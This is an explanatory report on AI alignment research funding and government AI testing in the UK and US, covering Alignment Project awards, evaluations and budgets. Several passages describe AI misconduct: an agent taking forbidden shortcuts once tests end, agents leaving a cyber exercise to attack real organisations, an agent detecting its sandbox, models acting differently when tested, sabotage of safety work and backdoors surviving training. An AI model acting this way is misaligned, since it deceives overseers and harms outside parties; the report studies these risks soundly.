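This is a type of *prover-verifier game*, in which a trusted but limited verifier learns to solve problems by querying a stronger, untrusted system. Using a checker without goals removes one source of deception, but a clever proposer could still fool it. Their messages might also be easy to read but omit what actually led to the hypothesis.

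Bengio's version of scalable oversight is based on Bayesian reasoning, which assigns probabilities to possible explanations and updates them as evidence arrives. In general, doing this exactly takes exponential time. For example, 50 yes-or-no facts have about a quadrillion possible combinations. A practical Scientist AI would have to approximate, so any guarantee would have to allow for approximation errors. AISI asked theorists to work out what weaker guarantee might still be achievable.

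### Economics for systems that can forget

Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying two branches of economics to AI. *Mechanism design* means choosing rules that lead people to act well even when they follow their own interests. For example, a well-designed auction gets bidders to reveal what they would pay. In *information design*, the rules stay fixed and the designer changes what each person knows.

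Researchers funded by the Alignment Project are studying how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs this creates. For example, an assistant that learns a user dislikes criticism could become more pleasant and less useful. They are also studying "memory design". A developer can make an AI system forget, which an employer cannot do with an employee.

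An invented example shows how this could matter. Suppose an AI agent does 100 tasks, and the first ten are tests. On each task it can take a forbidden shortcut worth 1 point to it, but it loses 20 points if it does so during a test. An agent that remembers how many tasks it has done will behave well for the first ten, then take 90 shortcuts. If the developer wipes its memory after every task, the agent only knows that each task has a 10% chance of being a test. Its expected gain from a shortcut is

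(0.9 × 1) − (0.1 × 20) = −1.1

so it behaves well throughout. The developer could get the same result by scattering the tests at random among the 100 tasks, which changes the rules instead of the agent's knowledge. This would be better for a user who wants the assistant to remember earlier conversations, but the developer would have to keep testing after release.

The example assumes that the agent weighs gains and losses consistently and finds no clues in the tasks. The main doubt about applying economic theory to real models is that they do not always behave this way. The theory is more likely to fit future agents that plan carefully, which are also the agents the fund is most concerned about.

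### An optimiser with predictable results

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying the *optimiser*, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Its purpose is to reduce the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model is doing. People often compare the process to a ball rolling through a landscape whose height is the loss. With ordinary methods, friction slows the ball until it settles in a valley that is hard to predict.

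Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent. It has no friction, so the ball never settles. Instead, its laws of motion make it spend more time in low places, and a known probability distribution describes how much time it spends in each. In one simple version of such a system, if the ball eventually explores the whole landscape, the time it spends near a particular setting of the weights is proportional to

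1 / L^(d/2)

where L is the loss at that setting and d is the number of weights. Suppose a tiny model has ten weights and its landscape has two valleys of equal size, with losses of 0.1 and 0.2. The ball spends 2^5, or 32, times as long in the better valley.

But if the worse valley is twice as wide in all ten directions, its volume is 1,024 times larger, and the ball spends 32 times as long there instead. To make a prediction, researchers therefore need to know both the formula and the shape of the landscape, which is extremely hard to measure in a model with billions of weights.

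The project will test the method on larger models. As part of this, it will test whether a change to the attention blocks of a transformer, the standard design for language models, speeds up training. The phrase "symmetry breaking" in the project's title may explain the change. Parts of an attention block can rotate together without affecting the output, and a frictionless ball can get trapped in that kind of circular motion.

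Silverstein and Ganguli also want to find out whether predicting training would let them control it. They hope to steer it towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. This will be difficult if both kinds do equally well in training, because the formula depends only on the loss and would then favour whichever kind takes up more space. The researchers would have to change the loss or the landscape to separate them. Still, if the method works on large models, it would be useful beyond alignment, since unpredictable training also costs companies money.

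### Seven more awards

Brooks describes four Canadian projects, each receiving C$165,000 for one year with a possible second year. Together they use C$660,000 of the C$1 million that CIFAR committed, leaving enough to extend about two of them. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* reports two more projects, from California, and the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, announced another. The table includes these seven and the three described above.

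| Project | Where | Field | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | LawZero | Machine learning | Building a new kind of system |
| Mechanism and information design | Yale and MIT | Economics | Theory |
| Precision optimisation | Stanford | Physics and machine learning | Theory and experiments |
| Safety guarantees for groups of AI agents | University of Toronto | Game theory | Theory |
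| Corrective training against resistant behaviour | University of Alberta | Statistics | Theory |
| Rare failures of language models | University of Alberta | Statistics | Methods of measurement |
| Simulated particle physics data for studying how AI learns | University of Toronto | Physics | Theory and experiments |
| A mathematical model of misalignment | Stanford | Mathematics | Theory |
| Data needed to reflect honest human preferences | Stanford | Statistics | Theory |
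| Models' awareness of being tested | ELLIS Institute | Machine learning | Experiments |

Only the last project is mainly about experiments on language models like those in use today. None of the ten is specifically about debate, which is prominent in the agenda, though Scientist AI comes close. This mix fits AISI's aim of bringing in other disciplines. The ten projects do not show the balance of all 60 awards, because AISI chose three of them as examples for their variety and the others come from a few institutions that publicised them.

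Bei Jiang's project at the University of Alberta studies failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests. Jiang plans to use statistical tools that other fields developed for rare events. One of them, splitting, breaks the route to a failure into stages. Suppose a failure happens once in a million runs and requires three steps, each with a 1% chance once the previous one has happened. To see about 100 failures directly, a tester would need 100 million runs. With splitting, the tester does 10,000 runs, restarts another 10,000 from the 100 or so that reached the first step, and then restarts 10,000 more from those that reached the second. That takes 30,000 runs and gives a somewhat less precise estimate. The main difficulty in applying splitting to language models is identifying the intermediate steps towards a failure.

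Linglong Kong, also at Alberta, wants to know whether developers can rely on corrective training after a model has started to misbehave, or whether they need more basic safeguards. The "Sleeper Agents" experiments gave an early reason to doubt corrective training, because standard safety training failed to remove a planted backdoor. Kong's project would look for statistical conditions under which a correction can succeed with little data. Ben Van Roy, at Stanford, is studying how a training process could produce a dangerously misaligned system in the first place.

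Yonatan Kahn's project at Toronto uses simulated particle collisions as training data. Because researchers know the rules that generated the data, they can check whether a model has learnt those rules or a shortcut that merely predicts well. With text from the internet, they cannot be sure what patterns the model should find.

At the ELLIS Institute, five researchers will work full time for two years on models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. They plan to release benchmarks, ways to identify this awareness inside a model, and techniques for reducing it. They will also publish recipes for *model organisms*, models that researchers train to have a particular flaw so that they can study it. DSIT is funding the work. AISI had suggested four to six months for projects it funded directly, so it evidently made exceptions.

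Published results are only starting to appear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) came out in September, seven months after the awards, and acknowledges grants from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. It is part of a body of research on adding material about good behaviour partway through a model's training, in the hope that later alignment training will carry over better to new situations. OpenAI and Anthropic both published work on related questions earlier in 2026. Public funding is usually harder to justify where companies are active, but companies have less reason than outside researchers to look for weaknesses in their own methods. The researchers used AI systems, under supervision, to help generate ideas and run the experiments, which may explain how academic teams can keep up with a fast-moving subject.

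### Proofs or experiments

Two of the fund's advisers support the search for proofs. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, argues in a statement on AISI's site that proofs suit problems where a solution "must be robust to optimization pressure". Shafi Goldwasser's related reason is that AI systems are an attractive target for attackers.

Optimisation pressure is what happens when a system searches hard for anything that scores well. Suppose an automated grader is very good and wrongly approves only one bad answer in 1,000. If a model tries 5,000 different bad answers during training, the chance that at least one gets through is

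1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3%

When a model finds an answer that the grader wrongly scores highly, training rewards that answer, and the model learns to produce more like it. The grader looked reliable in tests because nobody was searching for its mistakes. A proof that the grader scores every possible answer correctly would rule out such mistakes.

RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, makes a similar argument from cryptography. Its founders want to define exactly what safety means and then design systems that meet the definition, as cryptographers did with secure communication. Like Dalrymple, they think testing cannot show that a whole class of failures is absent. The success of this method in cryptography is encouraging, but safety is harder to define than secrecy because people disagree about what an AI system should do, whereas a cryptographer can define a secret message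 fairly easily.

Resolution's founders make the strongest claim for theory, writing that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". They believe that AI companies have put most of their safety research into a few mostly experimental approaches. But they accept that a further experiment could always add confidence, because their own proofs will describe simplified systems. Resolution mainly seeks proofs about how training shapes a system, whereas ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme seeks proofs about what a system does.

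A guaranteed error rate may also be less reassuring than it sounds. If a method ensures that 99.9% of a model's answers are right, the model would still make about 1,000 errors in a million research tasks. Those errors might do little harm if they were random, but a model that could choose where to make them might put all 1,000 in the code that monitors other models.

Experiments are useful because they test the systems people actually use. By running its agents, AISI found that they would leave a cyber exercise and take action against real organisations, which no theorist had predicted. Companies can also use an experimental result in their next model, while a theorem about idealised training may never apply to it. AISI's own evaluators also use experiments. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), models acted as research assistants in a simulated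 AI company, and the researchers looked for attempts to sabotage safety work.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that the approach in the same study might miss a saboteur that acts only when it is very confident of not getting caught, or that waits for some other trigger. They also tested whether models could distinguish records of real coding work from records produced by the test software, and every model did little better than guessing. This is reassuring about those records, but it is weaker evidence about future models or less realistic tests. The OpenClaw agent, after all, had worked out that it was in AISI's sandbox.

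UK AISI's alignment team tried to combine the two approaches in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) describes dividing a broad safety claim into smaller problems that different researchers can work on at the same time, using proofs for some and experiments for others. For debate, a theorist might prove that the honest debater wins if human judges make few systematic errors, while psychologists measure how many they make. If the judges are too biased, the theorist has to find a form of debate that tolerates more bias. UK AISI therefore asked for experiments on debate and other oversight methods as well as proofs.

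This division of labour seems better than either approach alone, although it has the same weakness as the ledger. If every part of a safety case has to hold, an error in one part can undermine the whole argument. The parts that connect the mathematics to real models are the most likely to fail and attract the least interest from specialists on either side.

Theory is also becoming cheaper. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that Resolution used AI agents to put the resolution of singularities, a major piece of existing mathematics, into a form that a computer can check. A researcher and the agents drew up a 112-page plan, and the agents then wrote about 600,000 lines in the proof language Lean. The work took about a week and cost an estimated $135,000 (roughly £100,000), less than a quarter of the Alignment Project's average award. The mathematics helps to describe the shape and size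 of the valleys in a loss landscape, which Silverstein and Ganguli's formula leaves out. But the agents were following published proofs, so they did not have to judge which questions were worth asking, the skill that Resolution thinks models still lack.

Some critics doubt that either approach can succeed in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about superintelligence for decades, debated Irving at a conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky expects aligning superintelligent systems to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving strongly disagreed. Resolution also intends to look for evidence of why alignment is hard, which would be useful even if Yudkowsky is right. AISI likewise asked the fund's applicants for impossibility results. A proof that a popular method cannot work might persuade a government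 or company that more testing of it would not be enough.

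## United States programmes from 2025

The American body that tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 with its British counterpart has changed its name twice since the start of 2025. It still tests unreleased models but now puts more weight on national security and competition with China. In 2026 two of its directors left, and officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its reviews of AI models.

### Two new names

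In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. In March 2026 NIST listed five focus areas for the center: spreading AI use through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries (NIST, 2026).

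Security covers much of what a safety institute would test anyway, such as whether a model can break into computer networks or help someone make a chemical weapon. It covers alignment less clearly. A model that pursues aims its developers did not intend could be a security problem, but none of the five areas explicitly includes this.

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the center to work with leading American developers. It also called for the center, DARPA and NSF to support research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness. These subjects are much closer to alignment research than most of the center's publications, which mainly cover evaluation.

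The center changed its name for the second time in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, but in the center's name it means AI in general, because "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for the technology. NIST's recent documents use "SI" in the same way.

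### Agreements to test unreleased models

In May 2026 the center signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported.

The agreements cover evaluation before and after release, and other research. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give the center versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. Testers from across the government can take part, and some of the work can happen on classified systems. Specialists from several agencies also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Developers may voluntarily improve their products in response to the results.

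Developers supply the models, and federal agencies supply the testers and secret knowledge. The center has little money for its share of the work. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Coefficient Giving may give Resolution 16 times as much as the center receives in a year.

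The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on leading models that were still unreleased. A small team can do this partly because the developers have already paid to build the models and, in many cases, to test them.

The center has also signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI systems before the government buys them. The center has no legal power to make developers fix the faults it finds, but this agreement could give them a commercial reason to do so, because a fault might cost them a government contract.

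### DualChem

The center and Scale AI, a company that builds tests and testing systems for businesses and governments, announced a cooperative research agreement in February 2025. Its first product, a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, came out in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale contributed experience in building evaluations, while the government contributed knowledge of the risks and an ability to bring experts together. The government also chose chemistry as the first subject.

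DualChem is a benchmark of 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules and making compounds. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions are ambiguous, because a chemist might use the same procedure to make a useful material or a dangerous one. Earlier benchmarks mostly contained openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise and refuse.

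Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. With 600 questions, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points, so the best models' lead is too large to be explained by sampling error.

More worryingly, the models' ratings of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts' ratings. When a model did recognise that its answer could be used for harm, it usually answered anyway, which suggests that teaching models to spot dangerous questions will not be enough to make them cautious. Researchers would expect a sensible model to refuse more often as the risk rises and the benefit falls, but Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, reported no such pattern.

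Scale has kept the test data private, and NIST has taken a similar approach with its AI Technology Evaluation, a platform it introduced in July 2026. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the platform uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Test data is harder to keep secret with today's models than it was in the TrojAI programme, where NIST ran each team's software on machines with no internet connection. When a model runs on its developer's computers, testers have to send the questions there and trust the developer not to keep them for training.

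Scale hopes to repeat the process in other fields and says it could give the government "a true governmentwide testing capacity". A partner that covers its own costs is very attractive to a center with $10 million a year. But Scale also sells evaluation services, and a benchmark it built with the government helps it sell more of them. The government reduces this conflict of interest somewhat by choosing the subjects and interpreting the results itself.

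### How to measure uplift

A high score on DualChem shows that a model can answer chemistry questions, but not how much better a person would do with the model than without it, which evaluators call *uplift*. A novice might find the same answers in a textbook, in which case the uplift would be small, or might still fail in the laboratory despite having correct answers.

On 24 November 2026 the center published draft guidance on measuring uplift and asked for comments by 22 February 2027 (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). An earlier draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers tests without human participants. Both drafts describe voluntary practices, so their influence depends on whether developers and other testers adopt them.

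The usual way to measure uplift is a *randomised controlled trial*. Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot would help untrained people make a dangerous substance. They choose a harmless laboratory procedure that needs similar skills and recruit 60 volunteers. A computer randomly picks 30 who can use the internet and the chatbot, while the other 30 can use only the internet. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a chatbot may also be better at the task, and the researchers would then mistake their skill for an effect of the chatbot.

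In this invented trial, 12 of the 30 people with the chatbot succeed (40%), compared with 6 of the 30 without it (20%). The estimated uplift is

40% − 20% = 20 percentage points

Another 60 volunteers would probably give a somewhat different result. The standard error measures how much the estimate tends to vary between such trials:

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 30 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 30) ≈ 0.115, or 11.5 percentage points

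The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 23 points, so the true uplift could plausibly be anywhere from −3 to 43 points. This means the chatbot could slightly lower the success rate or more than triple it.

Because the range includes zero, the researchers would report no statistically significant effect. Reading this as evidence that the chatbot is safe would be a serious mistake. Even if the chatbot doubles the success rate from 20% to 40%, a trial of this size has only about a 40% chance of detecting the effect.

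Small trials can also mislead when they do find an effect. With success rates like these, the measured difference has to reach about 23 points to be statistically significant, which is more than the true difference of 20. Trials that find a significant effect will therefore tend to overestimate it. If only those trials get published, readers will think the chatbot is more dangerous than it is.

More participants would help, but the number needed rises quickly as the effect gets smaller. The table shows how many people a trial needs for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The last column assumes each participant costs $5,000 in pay, supervision and laboratory time.

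| Success rate without the chatbot | Success rate with it | People in each group | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | about 80 | $0.8 million |
| 20% | 30% | about 290 | $2.9 million |
| 20% | 25% | about 1,090 | $10.9 million |

On these assumptions, detecting a 5-point uplift would cost more than the center's entire annual budget. An uplift that small could still matter if thousands of people tried to make the substance.

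The most dangerous tasks are especially hard to study because almost every novice fails. If nobody succeeds in either a group of 30 with a chatbot or a group of 30 without one, the true success rate with the chatbot could still be as high as about 10%. Researchers can learn more by scoring each stage a person completes, although a chatbot that helps with the early stages may not help with the last one.

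If a fifth of the comparison group secretly use a similar chatbot, the group's expected success rate rises from 20% to 24%, and the measured uplift falls from 20 percentage points to 16. People who would not normally use AI are also getting harder to find, so researchers have to decide whether to compare a new model with no AI or with the models people already have. The first comparison measures the total effect of AI, while the second is more useful for deciding whether to release the new model.

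Trials also take so long that the developer may have replaced the model by the time researchers have recruited volunteers, run the sessions and analysed the results. A benchmark such as DualChem is much faster, so testers could use it to decide which models to put through a full trial.

### What the center stopped publishing

The center's reports became a political issue in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order on AI and security. It told the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models, and to decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

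A week later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the decision as part of a fight inside the White House over who should review powerful models and how much the public should see.

The center published several documents after it had reportedly stopped publishing its research, so ABC News's November report of a halt was too broad.

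| Date in 2026 | Publication | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Chinese model |
| 23 July | Assessment of Kimi K3, with AISI | Chinese model |
| 17 September | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | Chinese model |
| Autumn | Practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation | Guidance |
| 24 November | Draft practices for evaluating uplift | Guidance |

The uplift draft, which came out 16 days after ABC News's story, gives advice on methods. It is compatible with the reported pause, which concerned the results of tests on particular models. The assessments of Chinese models are harder to reconcile with the pause because they report such results. Either the pause was short or it did not apply to Chinese models.

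The change may also have been smaller than it sounded, because the public was already seeing little of the center's work on American models. NIST's list of the center's publications appears to contain no full assessment of an American model since the joint test of o1 in December 2024. Under new leadership, the center published two assessments of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, both before the order. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, far more than it had ever published.

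#### The Kimi K3 assessment

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a good example of what the center still publishes. This joint assessment of a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI came out a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot planned to let anyone download it. The assessment reports two main tests.

The first, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

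The other test was "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps gives a better comparison.

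Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had turned off the safeguards on the American models, so the two tests compare only the models' ability. In its report on GLM-5.2, NIST notes that people who run a downloaded model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however strong they are.

These reports are useful to companies considering cheap Chinese models and to people who defend computer networks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) drew on the center's September assessment in describing Anthropic's own tests of GLM-5.3. But the center's reports are lopsided, because they show that the best American models are much better at hacking than their Chinese rivals but include little about what those American models could do to a well-defended network. The British institute has told the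 public more about that, through its account of how two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy.

The center has some practical reasons for treating American and Chinese developers differently. An American developer that shares an unreleased model may expect the results to stay private, and could withdraw if they didn't. The center does not need a Chinese company's cooperation once its model is publicly available. Tracking competition with China is also part of the center's job. It could still publish a summary after an American model's release, as it did with AISI in 2024.

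### Closer to the White House

In April 2026 the government hired a director for the center and fired them within days. The replacement, presumably Chris Fall, whom NIST named director in May, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

The White House became more involved over the same period. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), summarising a story in The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to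 report informally to a White House office.

Critics worry that the White House could soften or hide findings that embarrass technology companies or the president. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that she wanted nonpartisan experts to do this work. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding. But the reported pause in June, months before the planned move, suggests that political officials could already decide what the center published.

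Supporters of the change argue that it could give the center more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department prompted it. This is plausible, since the June order gave the new classified testing process to other agencies, and a small unit inside NIST could easily lose a dispute with the NSA. Being close to the president's advisers might help the center get its warnings heard. So far, though, its $10 million budget has not increased.

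Both readings could be right, because a testing body can gain influence over government decisions while losing the freedom to publish its findings. Whether that trade-off is good depends partly on how well officials use the private results, which outsiders cannot check.

On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected to the reported pause in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, but not to Lutnick, whose department contains the center. The letter, which Budd's office published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), supports the NSA's role but asks the White House to let the center publish its research where possible. Budd's argument is mainly about competition. He says published findings help American developers and testers improve, and reports on weaknesses in Chinese models help businesses avoid them. More questions from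 Congress followed in August, and OpenAI urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

The administration did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. It said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on the risks of AI. In September, Trump had also asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, without explaining how the government would check that they complied.

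The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not release it either, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Secrecy is harder to justify for the framework than for the details of a hacking test, since companies and the public need to know which models the government tests and what happens if one does badly.

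The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by developers or contractors they choose. That claim omits the center's evaluations, but a customer deciding whether to trust an American model cannot use results the government keeps private.

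## Britain's 2026 spending and the independence of publicly funded research

Britain announced a large increase in spending on AI security in October 2026, while the US center still ran on $10 million a year. The government promised about £600 million for AI programmes, including £120 million for AISI, but set none of it aside for alignment research. Five weeks later AISI's directors warned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. AISI relies on AI companies for access to models, part of its grant money and some of its staff. MPs and outside writers have proposed ways to make it less dependent on these companies.

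### What the October package pays for

The government set out the measures on 24 October, four days before the annual Budget, but did not publish a total. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) gives a total of around £600 million. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) adds up the separate items and gets £621 million.

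| Item | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, for testing, research and technical standards | £120 million | Not stated |
| AI Biosecurity Lab, to detect biological threats | £100 million | Not stated |
| Tracking dangerous pathogens and developing treatments | £65 million | Not stated |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, for cyber defence | £70 million | Not stated |
| National Cyber Shield, including a £25 million fund for British firms | £60 million | Not stated |
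| Investment in British companies working on robotics and manufacturing | £60 million | Not stated |
| AI research and procurement contracts | £60 million | Not stated |
| Local AI partnerships | £30 million | Not stated |
| AI Economics Institute | £23 million | Three years |
| Chip design academy | £18 million | Not stated |
| Prize for AI solutions to public policy problems | £15 million | Not stated |

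The first five items are the security programmes, which total £415 million. Without dates, it is hard to tell how much difference the money will make. AISI's budget is roughly £60 million a year, judging by the Associated Press's comparison with the US center. An extra £120 million would triple that budget if spent in a single year, but would raise it by only half if spread over four years.

OpenAI and Anthropic also promised the biosecurity work up to £200 million in support, which is not in the table because it is not cash. OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic will give up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical help. At face value this is more than the £165 million of public money for the same programme, though the credits may cost the companies less to provide. The laboratory may build its methods around the donors' models, which would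 make it harder to switch suppliers when the credits run out.

A month later, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reported £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Adding this to the October package would almost certainly count some money twice. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes AISI's £120 million as part of the Budget, and the £130 million for cyber programmes also fits the later description. The two announcements total £871 million if only those two sums overlap, or £621 million if the October package already included all of the £500 million. The Prime Minister's Office also mentions £200 million of public money from the last Spending Review, which is separate from the companies' credits.

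The government has not publicly committed any of this package specifically to alignment research. AISI could spend part of its £120 million on it, and some of the £60 million for research and procurement might also reach alignment researchers, but the government has not said how much in either case. If AISI spent a tenth of its new money on alignment, that would be £12 million, less than half the size of the Alignment Project.

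### From safety to security

AISI took its present name in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a Commons committee that the institute would focus on serious security risks, such as weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would set up a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle left to other programmes in the department.

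Most of these risks come from people who misuse AI. Alignment research does little to prevent that, because a model that does exactly what its user wants can still help a criminal. But Kyle also wrote that the models themselves might be dangerous, and that the government could not ignore the possibility. AISI launched the Alignment Project five months later. The change of name therefore seems to have hurt AISI's work on social harms more than its work on alignment.

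In autumn 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) also took on the job of helping to write standards for AI developers. Burnham had promised at the United Nations in September to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, argues that risks now appear while a company is still developing a model, so tests shortly before release may come too late. AISI wants to work with developers on good practice that could later become formal technical standards, but it is not seeking to impose requirements on them.

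### The letter of 29 November

Seven weeks later, AISI's two directors gave a much stronger warning in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They told Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The concern is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. The directors thought this had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

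This would be a problem for researchers as well as testers. Suppose a company takes 12 months to build a new generation of models, and each generation cuts the time needed for the next by a quarter. The waits between models would be 12, 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months. A researcher who started a six-month project at the beginning of the fourth wait would finish after a better model had replaced the one being studied. Shortages of chips or slow experiments could stop the waits from shrinking this way, and the directors said they were highly uncertain about what would happen.

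Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes their judgement that "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They also warned that clear signs of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way.

If today's alignment techniques may fail on stronger systems, as this diagnosis suggests, better ones are needed, and a government that waits for clear evidence of the danger would leave very little time to invent them. But the response so far has been about standards and oversight. Burnham called for international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and preventing misuse. AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain, which chairs the G20 in 2027, hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's statement promised no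 new money for alignment research and did not mention a second round of the Alignment Project.

On 2 December the AI Security Institute (AISI) published an introduction to *monitorability*, meaning how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can catch mistakes and unauthorised actions or strategies. Even if alignment fails, monitoring can let people step in before the system does much damage. It can't fully replace alignment research, though, because some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops. For example, a model that no longer writes out its reasoning in ordinary language would be much harder to check.

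### Company money

AISI's independence matters more now that it advises the government on whether AI companies are moving too fast. Those companies could influence publicly funded research by helping to pay for it, deciding who gets access to their models, or exchanging staff with the government.

OpenAI provides about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also contribute. When the fund opened, City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* noted that such heavy reliance on companies raised questions about independence. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, reported that a House of Lords committee had already warned in early 2024 of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the interests of the companies they are supposed to oversee.

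A company can influence the research it pays for without falsifying anything, by preferring questions whose answers would improve its products. A proof that a popular training method can never be made safe would be very useful to the public but could be expensive for a company that relies on the method. There is no public evidence that a company has blocked or changed a project in the Alignment Project.

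Medical researchers have measured this kind of influence much more thoroughly. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies with and without company sponsorship. The review was done for Cochrane, a charity that combines the results of medical research. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as the others to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

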